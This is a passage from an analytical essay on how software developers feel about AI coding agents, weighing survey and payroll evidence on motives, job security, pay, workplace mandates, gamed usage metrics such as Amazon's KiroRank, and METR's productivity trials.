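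Builders had a more mixed experience. They described drawbacks, but they valued AI for large, tedious changes to existing code and for small improvements that otherwise wouldn't have been worth the time. Some said they had fallen even more in love with coding because typing no longer held them back, so enjoying code doesn't necessarily make someone dislike agents. Their pleasure seems to come from deciding how the code should work, which they can still do with an agent.

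Orosz and Nilsson conclude that AI amplifies the tendencies engineers already had. That is close to Orchard's view, but the survey can't really test it, because they identified the types from the same responses they used to describe each type's attitude to AI. An engineer who writes excitedly about how much faster he now ships is likely to be classed as a shipper, and his excitement then counts as evidence that shippers are excited about AI. In a fair test, people would say what they enjoy about software first, preferably before they have used an agent, and give their views on AI only later. The survey's questions were mainly about tools and mostly optional, so people with something to say probably had the most influence on the types.

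### Personality

Personality could explain differences between people that surveys of motives miss. Psychologists often describe it with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality (a tendency to anxiety and low mood) and open-mindedness.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, found twelve studies on personality and people's perceptions of tools like ChatGPT. All twelve reported some connection, but none concerned software development. They then surveyed 29 developers at three companies, and 11 about a year later. In both surveys, more extraverted developers reported better experiences with AI in their private programming. More agreeable developers reported worse experiences with AI at work in the first survey and better ones in the second.

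With samples this small, such a reversal is unsurprising. Among 11 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.6 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and few links between personality and opinion are that strong. Five traits and three kinds of outcome (expectations, experiences at work and private use) also give at least 15 chances to find something. If personality had no effect at all, and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

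1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

or slightly better than even. The result for extraversion is more interesting because it appeared twice, but some earlier research on attitudes to AI in general found that introverts were the more positive ones. Wittig and colleagues present their findings as first indications that need larger samples.

Valovy had more participants and stronger evidence for his finding that people were more motivated in programming roles that suited their personality. His experiments used roles from pair programming, in which a "pilot" writes the code while a "navigator" reviews it and suggests directions. He expected open-minded people to prefer being the pilot, outgoing and agreeable people to prefer navigating, and anxious introverts to prefer working alone. Someone who enjoys navigating for a colleague may well enjoy reviewing and directing an AI agent's work.

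But Valovy measured personality with only two questions per trait, and temperament is not the same as motive. A cheerful extravert could love writing code, and Valovy's anxious "Craftsperson" might program only for the salary.

### Motive against its rivals

Of the factors Choudhuri and colleagues compared, experience with AI predicted openness best, followed by the value and demands of the task, then identity alignment. Seniority had no clear effect. Motive therefore seems to matter less than experience with AI but more than seniority. This ranking is provisional, partly because identity alignment is a rough measure of motive and the regression didn't include manager quality or tool quality.

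In some interviews, experience with AI seems to cause enthusiasm. For *The AI-Native Developer*, Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 developers fluent with AI. Brian Houck, a co-author, describes four stages the developers went through. As sceptics, they found that AI suggestions interrupted them and made extra work. They persisted because they saw fluency with AI becoming a career advantage, and small successes, such as an explanation of a cryptic error, turned them into explorers. They then became collaborators, who used AI from the start of a task, and finally strategists, who directed several agents at once. The strategists expected AI to write 90–100% of code within two years, and the prospect energized them.

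If most developers follow this path, a developer's opinion of AI may depend mostly on how far along it she is, and little on why she took up programming. But the researchers interviewed only people who had reached fluency, so they probably missed anyone who tried AI for a year and still hated it. Vella and Blincoe questioned the same 95 engineers twice, six months apart, and found that some aspects of their working experience had got worse, so practice does not reliably win people over. Motives may still matter, too. The sceptics in the interviews persisted for the sake of their careers, which is an income motive, and a developer without that worry might have stopped.

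Seniority is a weak predictor in other data too. In a survey of 3,380 developers by Zakharov and colleagues, cited by Mali and colleagues, experience did not predict whether people adopted AI, but it did predict how they saw it. Less experienced developers mainly treated AI as a teacher, while experienced ones more often treated it as a junior colleague or a content generator, or gave it no role. Stack Overflow's 2025 favourability figures hardly varied with experience. The larger drop in Mali and colleagues' own survey suggests that senior developers may have more to miss, but they aren't noticeably more hostile to the tools.

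Segal and Rachitsky found that manager quality was the strongest driver of burnout and one of the strongest drivers of everything else they measured. It is therefore a serious alternative to motives as an explanation of distress, but a weaker one for opinions about AI, since burnt-out developers may like their agents and blame their employer. Managers could still affect those opinions indirectly, for example by letting developers choose which work to delegate.

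Of the rival explanations, these studies account for tool quality least well. Microsoft's developers often gave poor quality as their reason for limiting AI. About 91% identified with system design, but they also doubted that AI had the knowledge of their context or the long-term vision to do it. Love of the work and distrust of the tool would both make developers less open to AI, so a regression that includes only love of the work may attribute to it some of the effect of distrust. The researchers accounted for average differences between tasks, but not for the same agent doing well on one developer's code and badly on another's.

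Agents have improved greatly since July 2025, so developers' current views could separate the two explanations. If Microsoft's developers now want much more help with system design but identify with that work as strongly as before, their earlier reluctance was mostly about the tools. If they are still as reluctant, identity becomes the better explanation.

None of these studies measures the craft, income and leverage motives together. Identity alignment captures some of the craft motive, but the Microsoft survey has no question about pay. Its value scale combines importance to the project with importance to personal goals, so a developer who values coding because it supports her family could give the same rating as one who values it because it gets features built. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) asked employees why they used an AI assistant,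 but not why they programmed. Most people in every division named efficiency and productivity, but a developer who loves the craft could give that answer because her manager compares her output with her colleagues', as readily as someone who wants to build more.

Leaving out pay makes even the small effect of identity hard to interpret. Developers who identify most strongly with coding have often spent years getting good at it, and their salaries may depend on that skill staying scarce. When they hesitate to hand code to an agent, they could be protecting work they love, their income, or both.

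## How much of the distress is about pay and job security?

A developer who worries about income may fear losing her job, doing more work for the same pay, or losing bargaining power as her scarce skill becomes common. She can have one of these fears without the others. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 22% of tech workers feared losing their job to AI, while 51% feared more work for the same pay. Records of hiring, layoffs and pay can help us judge how well founded each fear is, but not how much distress it causes.

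### Losing a job

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll provider for American firms. Their main sample covers full-time workers at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people at a time. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and split them into fifths.

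They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths with people of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment fell about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

below where it would have been if it had kept pace. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so the 19% is not the share of young people who lost their jobs.

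Few young workers seem to have lost their jobs. After 2022, they became less likely to leave their employers, and the rate fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in others. The employment gap between those occupations opened because employers hired fewer young people. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. So the people with the most reason to fear for their income are those trying to get a first job, who seldom appear in surveys of professional developers.

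AI may not have caused the gap. Critics, including economists at Google, objected as soon as Brynjolfsson and colleagues published a first version in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Another possible explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same result after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, though their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

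Among young workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew about 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation made more difference, reducing the gap to 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

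The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell only 2 points behind the least exposed in that survey, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of their work, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Relatively few developers work in those sectors, so the discrepancy may matter less for them.

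The timing doesn't fit well with coding agents as the explanation. The gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, only months after agents reached a mass market, so employers had cut back on young workers well before most companies could give an agent a whole task. Chat assistants and the expectation of better tools could both have contributed.

Canadian studies find less evidence that AI is reducing employment. Mehdi and Frenette (2026) report in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A later Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure. Royer and Tapp (2026) found in *The Weakest Link* that the weakness in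 Canada's youth labour market is greatest among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers seldom compete for developers' jobs, so coding agents are unlikely to have caused most of that weakness.

These results conflict with the American ones less than they seem to. Total employment in exposed occupations also grew in the American payroll data. The Bank of Canada also found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while people lose or leave those jobs at about the same rate as other jobs. France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. But firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as would be expected from other firms. The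 evidence from all three countries is more consistent with these occupations becoming harder to enter than with widespread dismissals.

### Developers' jobs in late 2026

None of these estimates is specific to developers, and the American gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. Recent figures on developers come from Indeed Hiring Lab (the research arm of a job site), Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026), and Stanford's AI Index. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports the AI Index figures, citing CNBC.

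| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| US developers aged 22–25 in work | Nearly 20% fewer than in 2024 |
| US software development postings on Indeed | Almost 15% above February 2025, but 27.5% below the pre-pandemic level |
| Engineering openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide | Up 2.5% in a year |
| Software engineers hired by US companies, May 2025 to April 2026 | About 113,000, against a peak of 239,000 in 2022 |

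The AI Index's figure for the fall among young developers is not independent evidence for the Stanford study, because the Index cites that study and the figure may well come from the same payroll data.

Haldar points out that vacancies can rise while young developers' employment falls, because vacancies measure advertised jobs and employment measures filled ones. The two trends are compatible if most of the new jobs are closed to beginners. In the first quarter of 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) classed 69.3% of software development postings as senior and only 4.5% as entry-level. The true share of junior jobs may be higher, since some employers recruit graduates directly from universities.

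The past year's rebound in developer postings hardly changed the share that were for senior roles. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase, but they were already about 69% of postings beforehand, assuming that total postings rose 14% and the senior share afterwards was 69.3%. Most of the shift towards senior roles happened over a longer period. In tech as a whole, their share rose by 9 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, mainly because the mid-level share fell. The entry-level share, which was already small, fell by just over one point.

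Openings are also a poor guide to the chance of getting hired. Since January 2024, engineering openings in Rachitsky's data have risen 44% while hiring has fallen 17%. He infers that good engineers are getting harder to recruit. Employers may instead be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research which found that generative AI led employers to post more such jobs. Hiring also falls when fewer people leave their jobs, so the halving of hires does not mean that half the jobs disappeared.

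A developer who already has a job is therefore safer than headlines about young workers suggest, but if she lost that job, she would probably have a harder time finding another. Her fear also has some basis, since nearly one in ten of Devographics' respondents had recently lost a job to layoffs, though not necessarily because of AI. Some companies use AI as a pretext for layoffs their owners already wanted, according to the writer and technologist Anil Dash in *What do coders do after AI?* (2026).

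### More work for the same pay

More than twice as many tech workers feared extra work for the same pay as feared losing their job, and the limited evidence partly supports the first fear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with one employer, inflation-adjusted pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed occupations. Meanwhile, output has risen. If a developer makes 30% more releases, as in Demirer and colleagues' data, and her salary stays the same, her employer pays about 23% less in wages per release (1/1.3 ≈ 0.77).

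Developers who produce more aren't necessarily working more, since an agent may do the extra part while they put in the same hours or fewer. Neither dataset records hours or effort. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of many developers' income, so employers could be sharing the gains or cutting total pay and these figures wouldn't show it.

A developer's experience depends partly on who sets her targets. LeadDev's *Managing the AI-driven developer identity crisis* (2026) reports that Meta has tied performance ratings and incentives to AI-driven output. If an employer raises its expectations as fast as agents raise output, a developer builds more but may have no more choice over what she builds or when she stops for the day. She could like the agent and still resent this arrangement.

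### Splitting skilled work into cheaper parts

The fear of losing bargaining power has a long history. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, argued that managers use technology and the division of labour to separate the planning of work from the doing of it. Labour-process theory is the sociological study of such struggles over how people work. Braverman built on Charles Babbage's 1832 point that an employer who hires one skilled person for a whole job pays the skilled rate even for the easy parts.

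To take invented numbers, suppose a developer costs $100 an hour and spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on design that only she can do. Someone less skilled could do the other 30 hours for $40 an hour. If the employer splits the job, the weekly cost falls from $4,000 to

10 × $100 + 30 × $40 = $2,200

An agent that did the 30 hours of work at $5 an hour would bring the cost down to $1,150. Braverman also argues that when managers control how the pieces of the work fit together, they can replace each worker more easily, and the worker has less say over pay, pace and method.

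The sociologist Philip Kraft applied this argument to software in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). He saw managers dividing the work between analysts who designed systems and coders who followed detailed instructions. He thought structured programming, which limits programmers to a few standard ways of organizing code, served the same purpose, because standard code makes programmers easier to replace. He expected most programming to become routine and closely managed, with a small group keeping the interesting work.

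For the next four decades, the profession mostly went the other way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still counts "computer programmers", who mainly turn other people's designs into code, separately. In 2022 it counted more than ten times as many software developers, who do more of the design themselves, and their median pay was about 30% higher. Routine work became cheaper, largely because software took it over, but few people got stuck doing it. Most developers kept design, coding and testing together in one job, as the library's developer did when she fixed the reminder emails by hand.

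Developers whose jobs became narrower did not necessarily earn less. Annie Vella, one of the researchers who defined supervisory engineering work, told LeadDev that developers' roles had become more specialized because demand for software exceeded the supply of people who could make it. Specialists who are hard to find have plenty of bargaining power, even if they do only a small part of the job.

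Kraft may still be proved right. The tools of his time required a trained programmer, while an agent takes instructions in plain language, so a product manager or an architect can now get a working prototype without a programmer. Whether this lowers developers' pay depends on which parts of the job agents take over. According to work by Autor and Thompson that Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, removing the parts that need little expertise can reduce the number of jobs but raise pay, because few people can do the work that remains. Removing the expert parts can lower pay, because more people can then do the job.

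Agents seem to do both, since they write the boilerplate that Brennan is glad to be rid of and also write well in languages that took Orosz years to learn. The two effects may be cancelling out, because developers' pay shows no clear loss of bargaining power so far. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) described growth in the wages offered in software development postings as "volatile, but trending up" through December 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the gap later shrank.

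Young developers' average pay may have risen only because companies stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which lifts the average without anyone getting a raise. Employers also rarely cut wages outright, so a loss of bargaining power could take years to show up in pay. Developers may notice it sooner as a loss of control over how they work. One developer told LeadDev he missed having autonomy after his former employer made staff switch from a simple code completion tool to a more powerful but less dependable AI one.

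### Do people who program for a living lose the most?

Dash expects coders who are motivated by income to be most at risk. He divides coders into a larger, quieter group who chose programming as a stable, well-paid career, and a smaller, more visible group who also program for its own sake, often since childhood. Many in the first group write standard business code, which agents can now produce in enormous quantities. Their employers can automate that work or give it to lower-paid product staff who direct the agents. Dash argues that learning another programming language in the evenings will not save them. Those who love coding may keep their jobs but hardly recognize the work, and he says they face real grief.

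Dash's claim is a reason to doubt that the split is mainly between people who love the craft and people who love the result. Those with the most to lose may be neither, and they write fewer essays. But Dash gives no data on the size of either group or on what has happened to their members. The hiring studies don't test his claim because they sort people by age and occupation, not by why they took up the job.

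Employers usually cannot see a developer's motives either. They decide which work to automate, so Dash's prediction holds only if people who program just for a living do more of the standard work. They may, because someone who also programs at weekends has more chances to learn unusual skills. But many people who love code write routine business software too, and if that work is automated, they would lose both their salary and work they enjoy. Someone who wanted only the salary could move to product management without regret if it paid as well. That path looks somewhat promising, since product managers' share of hiring among five core tech roles rose from 16% in 2021 to 21% in Rachitsky's latest data.

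Dash's labels also make his groups sound more distinct than they are. He describes the career-minded coders as people who don't see programming as part of their identity, but then says the change is hard for them because it affects their sense of self-worth and identity. People can take pride in supporting a family through skilled work.

The main reply to Dash, and to Braverman's followers, is that cheaper software will increase demand for the people who make it. Let AI multiply what each developer produces by *g*, and suppose the price of software falls in proportion. If demand has a constant price elasticity *ε*, meaning that buyers want roughly *ε*% more for each 1% fall in price, they will buy *g*^*ε* times as much. The number of developers needed then changes by a factor of

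*g*^*ε* / *g* = *g*^(*ε* − 1)

With *g* at 1.3, an elasticity of 1.5 means about 14% more developers, and an elasticity of 0.5 means about 12% fewer. The number of developers grows only if the elasticity is above 1, because growth in demand then outweighs the labour saved.

Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, says in Fortune (2026) that demand for workers is growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI. Her colleagues at Indeed Hiring Lab found that the most exposed occupations lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026 but recovered the most in the final year. The developer rebound began at about the time Anthropic launched Claude Code. The researchers say this coincidence can't be ignored but doesn't prove causation. The same pattern would appear if postings were partly recovering from a deep fall and AI had no effect.

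Other figures are less encouraging. Rachitsky finds that engineering openings at tech companies have almost stopped growing. Indeed covers employers of every kind, so the new demand may come from banks, hospitals and shops that can now afford more software of their own. Use of new apps is flat in Demirer and colleagues' data, which also suggests a limit to demand, at least for consumer software. Even if the profession grows, developers who write standard business code may not benefit. More than 47% of developer postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026, so many of the new jobs may go to people who already have AI experience.

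The supply of developers could also shrink, since enrolment in US computing degrees has fallen. If fewer students qualify, those who do will eventually face less competition, which could restore some of the scarcity that has protected developers' pay. That would do little for people who graduated in 2026, because weak hiring at the start of a career can reduce wages for up to a decade.

### Grief in a safe job

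Well-paid senior developers have the least to fear about pay and job security at present, yet people with long careers wrote many of the best-known accounts of grief. If income worries drove most of the distress, recent graduates should be the most distressed. No survey has properly compared the two groups, but Christian Chung, who manages developers at the agency Fueled, told LeadDev that he sees fears of skill decay and loss of craft, particularly among senior developers.

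Developers may worry more about the future than the present. Suppose a developer earns $200,000 and sees a one in five chance that she will soon have to take a job at $140,000. Her expected loss is $12,000 a year, or 6% of her salary. That is enough to cause anxiety even in a job that looks safe, especially if she has a mortgage. A raise of somewhat more than $12,000 would make up for the risk, but it wouldn't help someone who misses holding a problem in her head while she types. Brennan doesn't enjoy using agents even though his job looks safe from them, and Lee stopped working for a year over Swift, which suggests that income wasn't his main worry.

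Pay can still make grief over the craft worse. When employers were hiring 239,000 engineers a year, a developer who hated a new way of working could look for a company that did things differently, perhaps for a little less money. With half as many hires, she may keep a secure job directing agents because she needs the salary, even though she mourns the work she used to do.

Salary is also a form of recognition. A developer whose skill was once scarce may feel diminished when it becomes cheap, even if her pay never falls, much as the Danish engineer did when his speed with a keyboard stopped mattering. A guaranteed income would remove her fear of poverty but leave that feeling mostly intact. For senior developers in secure jobs, income worries probably explain much of the anxiety and some of the feeling of being trapped, but only a small part of the grief.

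## Does disliking AI tools stop developers from using them?

Developers who dislike AI tools often use them anyway. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 22% of the people who rated AI tools viewed them unfavourably, and nearly everyone who gave a rating seems to have been a user. If so, roughly one in five AI users has a low opinion of the tools.

Some employers effectively require developers to use AI tools. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the online-shop company Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Other developers use them because they worry about falling behind. The sceptics who later became fluent with AI, for example, persisted at first because they thought it would help their careers.

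Colleagues' pace can have the same effect as an order. Suppose ten developers on a team would all rather write code by hand, and using an agent costs each of them $100 a week in lost enjoyment. Their manager compares their output. Falling behind the others costs a developer $150 a week in expected pay and job security, and getting ahead is worth the same amount. If everyone writes by hand, the first to switch gains $50. Once all ten have switched, nobody is ahead, each is $100 worse off than at the start, and anyone who goes back loses another $50. Adoption is 100%, though all ten would have voted against it. (Their employer and its customers may still gain from the extra software.)

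A developer who dislikes AI may also find it useful. She can object to what AI companies have done to the web and still have an agent write her boilerplate. Developers at Microsoft wanted less AI help with the tasks they identified with, but used AI more for those tasks.

### Using AI for show

When an employer measures AI use, staff can raise their usage figures without getting anything done. Amazon employees built a leaderboard called KiroRank that ranked colleagues by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that some staff were running AI on trivial tasks to inflate their usage. Roytburg (2026) calls this practice "tokenmaxxing" in *That doesn't sound very healthy*. Amazon shut the leaderboard down on 29 May.

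Amazon has given different explanations for closing its KiroRank leaderboard. Its announcement said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, according to 404 Media. But according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, a senior vice president acknowledged that it had created extra costs and asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only some employees had used KiroRank and that it discourages managers from judging productivity by token use.

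Several employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Others may have cheated because they enjoyed beating a ranking. The episode is good evidence that usage records can overstate real use, but it doesn't show how many people felt pressured.

Developers could use similar tricks on Meta's performance system, which ties ratings to AI-driven output. It tracks how many lines of code developers produce with and without AI, and how many bugs those lines contain. Dave Gauer, who wrote the essay about losing his social identity as a programmer, told LeadDev that some of the best programmers delete more code than they write.

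Some developers hide their AI use instead. In an earlier survey by Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, 40% said they did not always fully disclose how much they used AI at work, according to SecurityBrief. So figures based on what developers tell their employers could be too high or too low.

### The survey behind the autumn headlines

In October and November 2026, several news stories reported that developers use AI to satisfy their managers and that junior developers fear for their careers. The most detailed story, *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026), covers a newer Adaptavist survey of 1,000 developers in five countries.

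| What developers said | Share |
|---|---|
| Employers ask them to do more with fewer resources because of AI | 60% |
| AI use is becoming a formal performance measure | 58% |
| They use AI more often than necessary, to meet their organization's expectations | 52% |
| Employers judge them on how much they use AI rather than on quality | 47% |
| They would remove AI agents from the workforce entirely | 41% |
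| AI is making software development less enjoyable | 40% |
| They could lose their job if they do not use AI | 37% |

*Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* (Woollacott, 2026), published in November, also describes an Adaptavist survey of 1,000 developers in the UK, US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, almost certainly the same survey Sugue describes. It reports that nearly half of respondents think AI is making software development a less attractive career, which fits the 43% in Sugue's account. Two TechRadar stories, *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* (Cawley, 2026) and *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer* (Hale, 2026), probably rest on this survey too, since they appeared in the same weeks and made the same claim about pleasing managers. The autumn's headlines are therefore probably one piece of evidence.

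Some of them also overstate Adaptavist's numbers. Sugue opens by saying that half of developers use AI "mainly" to show management that they are adopting it, but the 52% figure is for using it more than necessary. A developer who needs an agent for 20 tasks a week and uses it for 22 belongs in the 52%, even though only a small part of her use is for show. According to Cawley's headline, "most" developers fear for their jobs if they don't use AI, but Adaptavist found that 37% do.

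The emphasis on juniors also looks doubtful. Among experienced developers, 57% said their career anxiety had increased, against 54% of those in mid-career and 52% of those early in their careers. These figures are no evidence that juniors are more anxious than their seniors. Juniors may not be less anxious either, because chance alone could easily produce a five-point difference if the three groups were about the same size.

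Sugue does not give the wording of the questions or explain how Adaptavist found its respondents, and both could matter a great deal. Someone who agrees that she uses AI "more than necessary" might mean once a month or all day. Adaptavist advises companies on how their software teams work, so it benefits if employers think they are handling AI badly. Its respondents also sound far more hostile to AI than Stack Overflow's. But respondents give nothing up by telling a survey they want agents out of the workforce, and a developer might say so to protect her job while quite liking the agent she uses.

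### Developers who refuse to work without AI

The nonprofit METR found developers reluctant to work without AI when it tried to update the results of an early trial. That trial ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, and they overestimated how much it helped them. METR began a second trial in August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) explains why the new results are unreliable.

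The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly allowed AI for some tasks and forbade it for others, and compared how long the tasks took. But more developers than before declined to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

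Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take her 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts her time from 65 hours to 42.5, or by 35%. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured time falls only from 45 hours to 40.5, or by 10%. The trial would also understate the time saved if the developers who refuse to take part are the ones AI helps most.

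Unfinished tasks may add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the tasks they finished would make working without AI look faster than it was. Agents also made task times harder to measure, since developers often did something unrelated while an agent worked.

In the raw results, returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect (the range for the returning group runs from 38% less time to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains are probably larger. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI does speed up the developers and tasks missing from the trial, and METR's first trial is a reason for caution about developers' own judgement. Developers may also avoid working without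 AI because it is tiresome, regardless of how long it takes. One participant compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Asking developers about their gains has the opposite weakness, since they can overestimate them. In a METR survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how unreliable such estimates can be. An early look at public work suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

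The refusals are good evidence that these developers use AI willingly. They chose their own tasks on their own projects, and no manager was tracking their AI use. METR paid $50 an hour whether or not the task allowed AI. If a developer would have done the same work anyway, and about half the hours would have been without AI, she gave up about $100 for each unaided hour she avoided by refusing. Part of her reason was probably to avoid the paperwork, and the lower rate also put people off, since METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial. METR does not report what share of developers refused, so we cannot tell from the trial how common such enthusiasm is.

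### The conditions developers set

Many developers want AI help under certain conditions. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) identified these conditions in *To Copilot and Beyond* by sorting the written answers from the survey of 860 Microsoft developers, again with help from language models.

Of the 353 developers who wrote substantive answers about development work, half wanted help clearing technical debt, such as renaming something throughout a large program. About 28% wanted checks for bugs and missing tests while they were still writing the code. They set four conditions again and again, which an agent fixing the library's reminder emails could meet as follows:

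- Explicit limits on its authority: it changes the scheduling code and asks before touching anything else.
- Provenance: it points to the lines and past decisions on which it based the fix.
- Signs of uncertainty: it admits that it doesn't know whether any branch is in another time zone.
- Least-privilege access: it can read the code but cannot open borrowers' records or merge its own change.

Developers wanted AI to take over the work around their craft but not the craft itself, a pattern Choudhuri and colleagues call "bounded delegation". The researchers expect this boundary to stay roughly where it is as models improve, because developers wanted to keep some tasks even when they thought AI could plausibly do them.

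That prediction is only partly convincing. Some developers wanted to keep design decisions because they thought a person should be accountable for them, and a better model wouldn't change that. Others complained that AI hallucinated designs or fell back on the same familiar pattern, and they may let it make more design decisions as it improves. It is also unclear which tasks count as craft. The most popular request was for help restructuring old code, but one Anthropic engineer got his "zen flow state" from that work.

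The conditions seem more durable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), published in November, analyzed 175 answers about what would make developers give agents more autonomy. Besides greater reliability, developers wanted autonomy that was "bounded, observable, and reversible". Developers risk less by letting an agent work alone if they can see what it is doing and undo it.

### What a reluctant developer can do

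The easiest response is to use AI selectively, as Brennan does when he works without it on projects he wants to learn from. This is probably also the most common response, but nobody has directly counted how many developers do it. The 23% of respondents in the JetBrains survey who still write most of their code by hand probably include some who are protecting work they enjoy and others whose languages or tools don't work well with agents.

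The most striking figure is for using AI for show, which Adaptavist puts at 52%. Even if that is accurate, it includes people who like AI and use a little more of it than they need.

A developer can also change roles. Annie Vella told LeadDev that she expects people who want to stay close to the code to find work, for example on performance, memory use and auditing what AI writes. Others might return to gathering requirements and designing systems, which used to be part of a developer's job. Vella is impatient with executives who promise "higher-value work" without describing it. There seem to be no figures on how many developers have changed roles because they dislike AI.

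A developer who goes freelance can choose her tools, though clients may still expect her to work as fast as someone who uses agents. One-person businesses rose in Stack Overflow's 2026 data, but there is little sign that developers are leaving employment in large numbers.

Finally, a developer who dislikes AI tools can leave her job. An Adaptavist manager warns of "an exodus, one KPI at a time" (a KPI is a performance target), but the company's published findings include no resignations. In the American payroll records, young workers have become less likely to leave their employers, though this may be due more to weak hiring than to contentment.

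### Mandates and voluntary adoption

Developers interviewed by LeadDev objected less to AI tools than to the mandates and metrics that came with them, as self-determination theory would predict.

Adaptavist's survey has the only direct comparison of morale. Among developers who said their employer was forcing AI on them, 61% reported more anxiety about their careers, compared with 54% of all respondents. The 54% includes the developers who felt forced, so the gap between them and the other respondents must be larger than 7 points. If half the respondents felt forced, the share among the others would be 47%, a gap of 14 points. But the mandates may not be causing the anxiety. Anxious people may be quicker to say they are being forced, and companies in trouble may be more likely both to issue mandates and to frighten their staff.

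Voluntary adoption doesn't guarantee good morale either. AI use was optional at the Danish firm that Alami and colleagues studied, yet all ten engineers there described some disruption to their identity. (The firm's "AI maturity" scale did add some encouragement from above.)

A mandate could even help some developers by getting them through the irritating early stage that fluent users remember. But Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which developers often abandoned tools that did not fit their way of working, however capable the tools were. Under a mandate, such developers may keep the tool open but work as before, and they would still appear as adopters in the usage records.

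In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a company told its developers to double their output and also paid for AI tools without usage limits. Many of them might have produced more without being told to, so output figures don't isolate the effect of the order.

The percentages on how many developers feel pressured to use AI, and how much it hurts their morale, therefore come from a single company with services to sell. Independent evidence confirms that the pressure exists but does not yet show how common it is. *From Delegation to Action Approval* quotes one developer who wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

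### Adoption and consent

DevITJobs, a jobs site, collected 15,729 survey responses for a report on European technology work. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 94% of respondents said their workplace already used AI tools, and 59% reported extensive use. The 94% could include developers who never use AI themselves but have colleagues who do.

Even a figure for personal use combines very different users, including the developer who turned down METR's money, the Amazon employee with a pointless task running, and all ten members of the team that would have preferred to write code by hand. High adoption implies that few developers refuse AI outright, but it is better evidence of consent where people can refuse without losing pay or standing, as METR's open-source developers could.

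Surveys could distinguish willing from unwilling users by asking about pressure as well as use. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from a Google research programme on how companies build software, include a question about how mandatory people feel it is to use AI at work, with answers from "not at all" to "extremely". Comparing those answers with each person's use and opinion of AI would show how many heavy users dislike the tools and feel obliged to use them. The question could still miss pressure from colleagues. A developer whose manager leaves the choice to her might answer "not at all", even if she uses an agent every day only because the rest of her team does.

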